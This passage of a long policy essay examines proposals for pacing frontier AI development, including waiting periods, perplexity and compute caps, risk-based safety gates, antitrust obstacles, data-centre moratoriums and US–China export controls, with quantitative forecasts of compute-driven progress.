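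Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could introduce a stronger model as a series of updates, each too small to count. A nine-month rule has a similar problem, because it is hard to say when a model's training has ended, as a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project proposal pointed out. The reader added that companies would build up more capable models without learning from real use whether they were aligned.

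Another kind of speed limit would temporarily cap how capable any developer's models may be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits that rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below some value until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

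*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says a perplexity limit would help, but that other measures would help more. A company could evade the limit, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so pass the test. Pachocki acknowledges other problems, including that perplexity misses any progress made after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August because of the risks, is one source of such progress.

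### Stopping models that are not safe enough

Lifland and colleagues' last option is a safety gate that caps risk. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government might require it to stay below 1% per month. In principle this is the best of the four options, because a company with a safer method could go faster. Companies would even have a reason to agree on safer training methods that were ten times less efficient.

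The 1% figure is only an illustration. A company that stayed exactly at that limit each month would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year. Five such companies with independent risks would together run a risk of about 45%. A tolerable limit would have to be far lower, but nobody can yet measure such small risks. Lifland and colleagues accept that the assessments would be subjective and the scheme hard to run well.

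Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) describes a gate that does not require the government to estimate the risk itself. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would test for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The developer would also publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of it.

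Anthropic lists several possible ways to enforce this system. In one, a government agency could act if a company had not published the required documents, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

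This is a much stronger power than California has under SB 53. But the framework predates the Hugging Face attack and does not account for it. Its remedies apply when a company deploys a model, so they would not stop a dangerous training run. Anthropic also copied its definition of a critical safety incident from the state laws, including the gap that let OpenAI's attack fall below California's reporting threshold.

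Amodei's November principles deal with part of this. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either if the danger to the public was unacceptable. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the models. Evaluators embedded in the company, with access close to an employee's, would check that its safeguards work as it claims. Anthropic already admits METR's evaluators on such terms but can withdraw their access, which a law could prevent.

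The simplest way for a company to get around a testing requirement is to choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. A company might also exploit a shortage of evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require federal testing before release but let a company release its model if the testing agency missed its deadline. If the agency had enough staff to test four models in time and companies submitted ten, companies could release the other six without a finished test.

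Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the more basic objection that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under heavy pressure to continue, assessors would probably accept weak arguments, and companies would carry on with official approval. Westover also compares gates to a plan to brake only when the car is near the edge of a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that braking takes longer than expected.

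That objection is a good reason to combine a gate with a limit on compute or speed, since such a limit can work even when nobody can measure the danger. It is a weaker reason to have no gate. Lifland shares most of Westover's doubts but still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because companies can't fairly weigh the risks of their own work.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

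If the leading companies all want to slow down, they could in theory do so without a law. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Companies usually get such an assurance through a contract, but a contract of this kind between competitors might be illegal.

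In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell is one of the clearest violations. A pact between AI companies to postpone new models looks a lot like such an agreement. The companies would also gain from it, because each could save money on training without fear of losing customers.

Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its members should not bid against each other because competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that this argument should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry from antitrust law. Agreements to hold back technology can also lead to antitrust suits. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution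 controls, and they settled.

A court might treat an AI safety agreement more leniently, especially if it covered only tests or security. But a company's lawyers can't count on that, and customers, rivals and state governments can sue even if the Justice Department promises not to. An antitrust suit followed Altman's public support for a slowdown before any formal agreement existed.

Government can remove the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown in two ways. It can pass a law requiring every company to wait 90 days, so that companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law. The president can also approve voluntary agreements for national defence under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims, but no one has tested whether a slowdown would qualify. The White House accord of September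 commits companies to internal controls and outside checks, but not to a common pace.

In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that no single laboratory or interest group should decide how fast AI advances, and that the decision should go through democratic processes.

### Could pacing backfire?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026), accusing established companies of writing rules that will keep competitors out. Anthropic's thresholds partly answer this accusation, because they would exempt small companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company that only wanted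 protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

But rules can also protect large companies from each other. If every developer may use up to 15% of its compute to build better models, a developer with twice as many chips as a rival keeps twice as much compute for research, and the rival can't catch up by devoting a larger share. A waiting period protects the leader less because it delays the leader's newest model while others get closer. Legislators who take Sacks's objection seriously therefore have a reason to prefer a waiting period.

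Leicht opposes a full pause, arguing that AI development would later resume from a worse position. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to this view, lists the advantages Leicht thinks a pause would give up: democracies control the chip supply chain, several developers are closely matched, and there is no large stock of unused compute. If chips pile up during a pause, companies could make a sudden leap when it ends. Leicht also expects that any pause that was enacted would be a poor one, imposed by one country alone and without limits on models inside laboratories.

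Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. A few months of delay at critical points may be enough if Amodei is right about the technical problem, but would only postpone the danger if alignment takes many years.

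Leicht's point about a stock of chips applies most to a short pause that ends abruptly. A government could reduce the leap that follows by replacing the pause with compute shares and raising the research share gradually. This would take some discipline, since companies would press for a quick return to normal.

Power over AI development could also be abused. An administration that can stop a training run could favour friendly companies or punish critics, and a vague standard such as "unacceptable risk" would make this easier to hide. Anthropic therefore suggests requiring the agency to go to court, act only on listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. A fixed waiting period requires less judgement than any risk assessment, so it gives officials fewer chances to play favourites. Lifland and colleagues admit that their risk ceiling is the option most vulnerable to malicious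 or incompetent officials.

### Is there the will in Washington?

Lifland and colleagues' claim that the government could require pacing now with almost no preparation is true of the technical side at most. A reader of the AI Futures Project proposal objected that no existing statute mentions limits on training runs or compute shares. The Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, and the Supreme Court has rejected President Trump's attempt to impose peacetime tariffs under emergency powers. The reader estimated that new legislation and the detailed rules under it could take four to six years.

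Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both readers are right, but about different kinds of law. Congress could quickly order a simple pause, but a system of audited compute shares would take longer because it needs inspectors, definitions and probably a new agency. Companies could shorten that delay by building the logging and auditing beforehand.

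AI companies' own leaders have asked for limits more than once. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

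Trump's response has shifted, but not to support. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026).

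On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). He might accept voluntary guardrails, or an arrangement that also bound China. A compulsory American limit on training looks unlikely while he opposes robust regulation, although his position in November was already less dismissive than "hoax".

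Distrust of the AI industry makes it harder for governments to control the pace of frontier AI. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) identifies the main barrier to a pause as a lack of trust in the industry, including the safety advocates who come from inside it. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House officials regarded AI leaders as a political liability. Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The same proposals may therefore be more effective coming from people with no financial stake in AI companies than from chief executives.

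Leicht is more optimistic that governments will act, but worries more about how well they will do it. He expects fast progress or further accidents to alarm politicians soon, and doubts that fear of China will hold them back. Without a workable plan, they might shut down one or two labs, ban new models or require all compute to be used for inference. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is fast for a major law but slow for regulating an industry that replaces its best models every few months.

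A measure that is harder to pass may still be the better one to prepare if it would delay AI progress for longer. With invented odds, a 90-day wait that delays automated research by two months and has a 30% chance of becoming law has an expected delay of 0.6 months. A compute cap that delays it by a year would match that with only a 5% chance of becoming law. But the wait is much simpler to administer, so Congress could have it in force while inspectors were still learning to audit the chips covered by the cap.

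## How far does computing power drive risk, and who can slow its growth?

The compute caps that Larsen and Dean propose would limit what AI companies do with their chips. Another approach is to slow the growth in the number of chips, or in the buildings and power supplies that chips need. Far more people can affect this growth, including town councils, state governors, chipmakers and lenders. Most of them are thinking about electricity bills or profits rather than an AI catastrophe.

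### What more compute does

With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and such models have consistently performed better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the growth in training compute as a major driver of AI progress. Compute also speeds up the search for better algorithms, because researchers usually have to try a new training method to see whether it works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference.

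The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) and *Data Insights* (October and November).

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 |
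| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the latest year |
| Spending on compute | 4-fold at Anthropic, 3-fold at OpenAI |

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. The leading developers still don't use most of the world's AI compute, so if chip production slowed, they could keep growing for a while by outbidding other buyers for chips.

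A shortage might also affect customers before it affects research. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps rising, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones. A modest cut in chip supply could raise the price of AI without delaying the next frontier model much.

### If compute grew half as fast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the clearest attempt to forecast from compute growth when AI will reach given levels of capability, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

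In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. An algorithm that is twice as good has the same effect as twice the compute. If Y follows a power law, which fits the past data, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is about 0.45. Doubling training compute with the same algorithms then lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

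Algorithms improve because companies run experiments, which use an amount of compute E. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while these two effects settle into a steady relation:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E,

where λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of a company's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and

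growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Because growth compounds, halving fivefold annual growth gives √5, or about 2.2-fold, not 2.5-fold.

Agents would need four doublings to manage a task 16 times as long as the longest they can manage in December 2026. At seven months per doubling, that would take 28 months, until April 2029. If compute growth halved immediately, each doubling would take 14 months, and agents would reach that length in August 2031.

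Halving compute growth always doubles the time left before a danger arrives, so it adds many years only when the danger is distant. If superintelligence is twelve months away, as Christiano fears it may be, halving compute growth today would postpone it by another twelve months.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, which imply that the company's compute growth will slow from about 2028. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than they otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would happen after growth slows.

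The power law is the best-supported part of the model. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. But two families is a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of the compute range. If returns to compute are diminishing, then under the model a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

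### When AI does the research

The most important assumption is that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

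By late 2026 there were signs that the acceleration Amodei describes might be beginning. According to Epoch AI, the value of the work that OpenAI's researchers get from coding agents was doubling roughly every month. But agent use is an input to research, and a researcher who runs ten times as many agents may get only slightly more done.

On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, so a new method seems to have sped up progress without a matching increase in compute growth. The index is not the same as the time horizon, and reasoning models also need more compute to run, but these results don't fit easily with strict proportionality between progress and compute growth.

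An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper allows researchers to contribute as well as compute. In that version the speed of progress is proportional to

1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of the research workforce,

with both growth rates in logarithms. OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6-fold a year, and they calculate that halving compute growth would then slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents could make the effective workforce grow much faster than that. The next table uses the same weights and fivefold growth in compute, and adds an invented case in which the effective workforce grows tenfold a year. The top left figure is set to 100.

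| | Workforce grows 1.6-fold | Workforce grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5-fold | 100 | 148 |
| Compute growth halved | 56 | 105 |

With enough AI researchers, progress would be slightly faster than before even if compute growth halved. Without the halving, it would be about 40% faster than that. This version of the model may overestimate how much AI researchers would speed up progress, because it assumes that extra thinking can easily make up for missing experiments. AI researchers also need chips to run, so a limit on compute would also limit how many there could be.

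Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from roughly 2 to 37. At a factor of 3.5, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 8 × 10²⁴ in two years, far below the threshold in California's SB 53.

If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at that rate, the time horizon would still double about every 15 months. On Whitfill and colleagues' main assumption, progress would eventually become much slower, because researchers would run out of ideas they could test on the same number of chips. On the software-only view, it might not slow at all. Compute therefore has a strong effect on risk only if experiments remain the bottleneck, and evidence from 2026 makes that less certain than it was when the model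 came out.

### What already slows growth

Even with no restrictions, building takes time. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | Main task | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
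| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. These longer waits slow growth because few investors will commit a trillion dollars at once. Most prefer to fund one stage, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. The trend at the time pointed to OpenAI having a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but Epoch AI thought the longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

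There is no clear sign of the slowdown yet. When Epoch AI made that forecast, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and by November 2026 it was growing threefold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. Companies can also shorten the usual waiting times, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

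Different shortages have held back growth at different times. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI found that advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, limited production in late 2024, and that memory was the bottleneck through 2025. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook still lists both as constraints, along with power equipment and grid connection delays. The agency projects that data centres' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

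Data centre delays are already common. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the data centres due in 2026 would open late, largely because of trouble getting electricity.

Funding could run short more suddenly than electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they depend increasingly on borrowing. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. A financial crisis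 could slow compute growth more than any existing law does, but its timing would be unplanned and it would do a great deal of other damage.

### Who could slow it on purpose?

Chipmakers could slow the growth of computing power more than almost anyone, because a handful of companies supply most of what a frontier data centre needs. ASML makes most of the critical equipment for advanced chip factories, and TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips. If either supplied less, AI companies could not quickly make up the shortfall elsewhere. But both companies, like the designers of AI chips, earn more by selling more, so they have no obvious reason to slow down. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

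The big cloud companies are in a similar position. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Any of them could build less, but it would then lose customers to the other four.

Lenders have a better reason to limit funding, because they lose money if AI earns less than its builders expect. They could charge higher interest or demand proof that a project has customers. Financial regulators could encourage this by requiring banks to hold more capital against AI loans. However, this would slow weak projects most, and a company with a profitable frontier model would be among the last to lose credit.

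The US government could slow more of the growth in computing power than anyone else. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, where US export controls already limit access to foreign chips. The US government could therefore slow most of the growth worldwide by restricting data centre construction at home, but Trump backed building more when he announced his safety accord with AI companies in September. Restrictions have instead come from states, counties and towns.

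### Moratoriums on data centres

New York became the first state to pause large data centres on 14 July 2026. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), Governor Hochul's order suspends discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts some centres, including those used mainly for medical care. The pause has no fixed deadline and lasts until the state has studied the effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Some legislators want the state to go further. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to the governor in early December.

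Texas followed on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to refuse new grid connections until they had audited the projects in the queue, as Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026) reports. The applications totalled 474 gigawatts, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, so most of these projects were never going to be built. Even if the audit rejected nine tenths of the queue, the rest could use as much power as a large part of today's global AI industry.

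This explains why much of the industry welcomed the pause. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reports that utilities, power producers and developers saw it as a way to separate credible projects from speculative ones. A serious developer might get its connection sooner once the speculators had gone. The Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’* reports that 250 to 300 projects are going through the audit.

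Other attempts at statewide bans have failed. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium that the legislature had approved, and a bill in Oklahoma also failed. Still, legislators have become less keen to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of the bills for the 2026 sessions created or increased incentives, down from 32% in an earlier review.

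Most restrictions are local. According to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026), at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction by August. Some acted before anyone had proposed a project. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, cited its limited water supply when it banned data centres through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

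Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures as 45 projects worth $68 billion. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). The project totals combine cancelled projects with ones that will open a few months late, so they don't show how much capacity was lost.

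### Did building simply move elsewhere?

Data centre construction can sometimes move easily to places without local limits. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, just across the state line in Minnesota. The moratorium applies only in Superior, so it does not affect the Google project.

The Texas order has larger gaps. It doesn't apply to El Paso, which is outside the state's main grid, or to projects that supply their own power. Latitude Media predicted that it would push a lot of development towards private, off-grid power, and New Project Media reports that several energy companies expected more demand for it. If they are right, many of the same data centres will still be built in Texas, with their own power plants. That might keep other customers' electricity bills from rising, but it wouldn't reduce AI risk.

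A local ban on data centres reduces total computing power only if it leaves too few sites or too little power for the available chips. Suppose chipmakers produce enough chips in a year to fill 10 gigawatts of data centres, and developers have sites and power for 12. If one state blocks 1 gigawatt, all the chips can still be installed elsewhere. If several states together block 4 gigawatts, only 8 remain, and 2 gigawatts' worth of chips cannot be installed. Local bans can therefore have no effect on the total for a long time, then start to reduce it as more places adopt them.

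Chip sales suggest that the total had not yet reached that point by late 2026, since buyers would be unlikely to order 2.5 times as much computing power each year if they had nowhere to put it. But it is too early to be sure, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a project that lost its permit in July 2026 would not have opened until about the summer of 2028. Much of the next round of construction is already under way. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as much as the largest data centre today.

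Local opponents' aims also limit how long their bans will last. They object mainly to higher bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. A developer can meet most of those objections by paying for grid upgrades or choosing a better site, which may be good for the town but ends the delay.

### Would the chips pile up?

Leicht objects that unused chips would allow a sudden leap after a pause. This objection is strongest when a government stops companies from training models but lets them keep buying hardware. Suppose that after a one-year pause, developers could immediately do a training run with five times the compute of their last one, a scale they would otherwise have reached in steps. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ, this would roughly double the time horizon in a single jump. After a two-year pause, the time horizon would more than quadruple. Developers would also have far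 more chips on which to run copies of the new model.

The model developed after the jump would be no more capable than the one developers would have had by then without a pause. The danger is that people would have no experience with the models in between, so they would have less warning of new problems. Researchers could study existing models during the pause, and if they made real progress on alignment, that might be worth more than the lost experience.

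Slowing the supply of hardware mostly avoids this problem, because companies can't suddenly switch on data centres they haven't built. They would also be unwise to store chips while waiting for permits. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so the same computing power would cost about a third less a year later. Companies would be more likely to order fewer chips or install them somewhere else.

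But the delay that prevents a quick rebound also makes these measures slow to work:

| What someone holds back | When AI development starts to slow | How long recovery takes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing chips | Almost at once | Almost no time |
| New data centres | After about 2 years | About 2 years |
| New advanced chip factories | After 4 to 5 years | 4 to 5 years |

A government that expects the worst danger in the 2030s could substantially reduce it by limiting new chip factories now. But if Amodei is right that a far more destructive version of the Hugging Face attack could come within 6 to 12 months, only limits on the use of existing chips would take effect in time.

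## Can governments change the rivalry between the United States and China?

The main argument against slowing down is that if the US government limited how American companies use their chips, Chinese companies could go on using theirs. In September 2026, after the heads of several American laboratories called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". He added, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Collins, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*).

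Such rivalry raises risk even if neither government wants a dangerous system. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take fewer precautions the more they mind losing to each other. Amodei wants to slow down, but has written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Anyone who believes that has a reason to accept more risk to stay ahead.

The rivalry also encourages the military use of AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) says one advantage of having more compute is that a country can run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. A commander who expects the enemy's AI to choose targets within seconds has a reason to let their own AI strike without waiting for a person to approve each strike. If that AI malfunctioned, it would already control weapons.

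### Export controls since 2022

The US government has tried hardest to affect the rivalry through export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. It can do this because American companies design the leading AI chips, and a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the equipment that advanced chip factories need.

| Date | Main change |
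|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan tighten their own equipment controls; the US adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of the high-speed memory that AI chips need |
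| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries |
| April to August 2025 | The US blocks sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them again |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump decides to allow licensed sales of the much more powerful H200, and new rules follow |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

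Because the controls covered physical exports, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent the same one in a foreign data centre. The November rule addresses this old gap by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sellers also face extra licensing requirements in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can still revise.

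### How much computing power does China have?

Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Epoch AI's figures for where chips have ended up since 2022 imply a ratio nearer seven to one. One participant in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said Chinese developers still rely heavily on American computing power.

The controls do not account for the whole gap, because Chinese companies also seem to be limiting their own supply by declining to buy a good American chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story). He attributed this to China trying to build its own chips, and said it was probably "many years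 behind".

Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This is compatible with Bessent's view, because the controls could leave China with less compute for several years and also give it a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. In that case, the controls would protect better against dangers that arrive soon than against dangers in the 2030s.

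Smuggling weakens the controls too. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The company supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Tang's account of the case shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

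Singapore has investigated whether somebody made false declarations about servers that went through its territory to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is making its own enquiries. These cases show a likely route for smuggled chips, but they don't show how many chips have been smuggled that way.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. This comparison is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and American companies make the strongest closed ones.

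*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared in the intervening 29 days.

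The lag therefore grows by a day each day and drops when a strong open model comes out. If Chinese companies released a model every 120 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 120/2 = 124 days, or about four months. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on hacking and related skills. The best open model in that comparison is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag differed greatly between tests with public questions and those with private ones.

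| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Those unreleased models matter most for the risk of an accident inside a laboratory, and no public index covers them.

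### What did the controls change?

A rough calculation gives the lag one might expect from the shortage of compute alone. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate better algorithms are worth a further factor of about 3.5. Together these amount to a 5 × 3.5 = 17.5-fold increase in compute each year. A developer with the same algorithms and a ninth of the compute would then be behind by

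ln 9 / ln 17.5 ≈ 0.77 years,

or about nine months. The 95% range of the estimate for algorithms gives lags of anywhere from 5 to 11 months.

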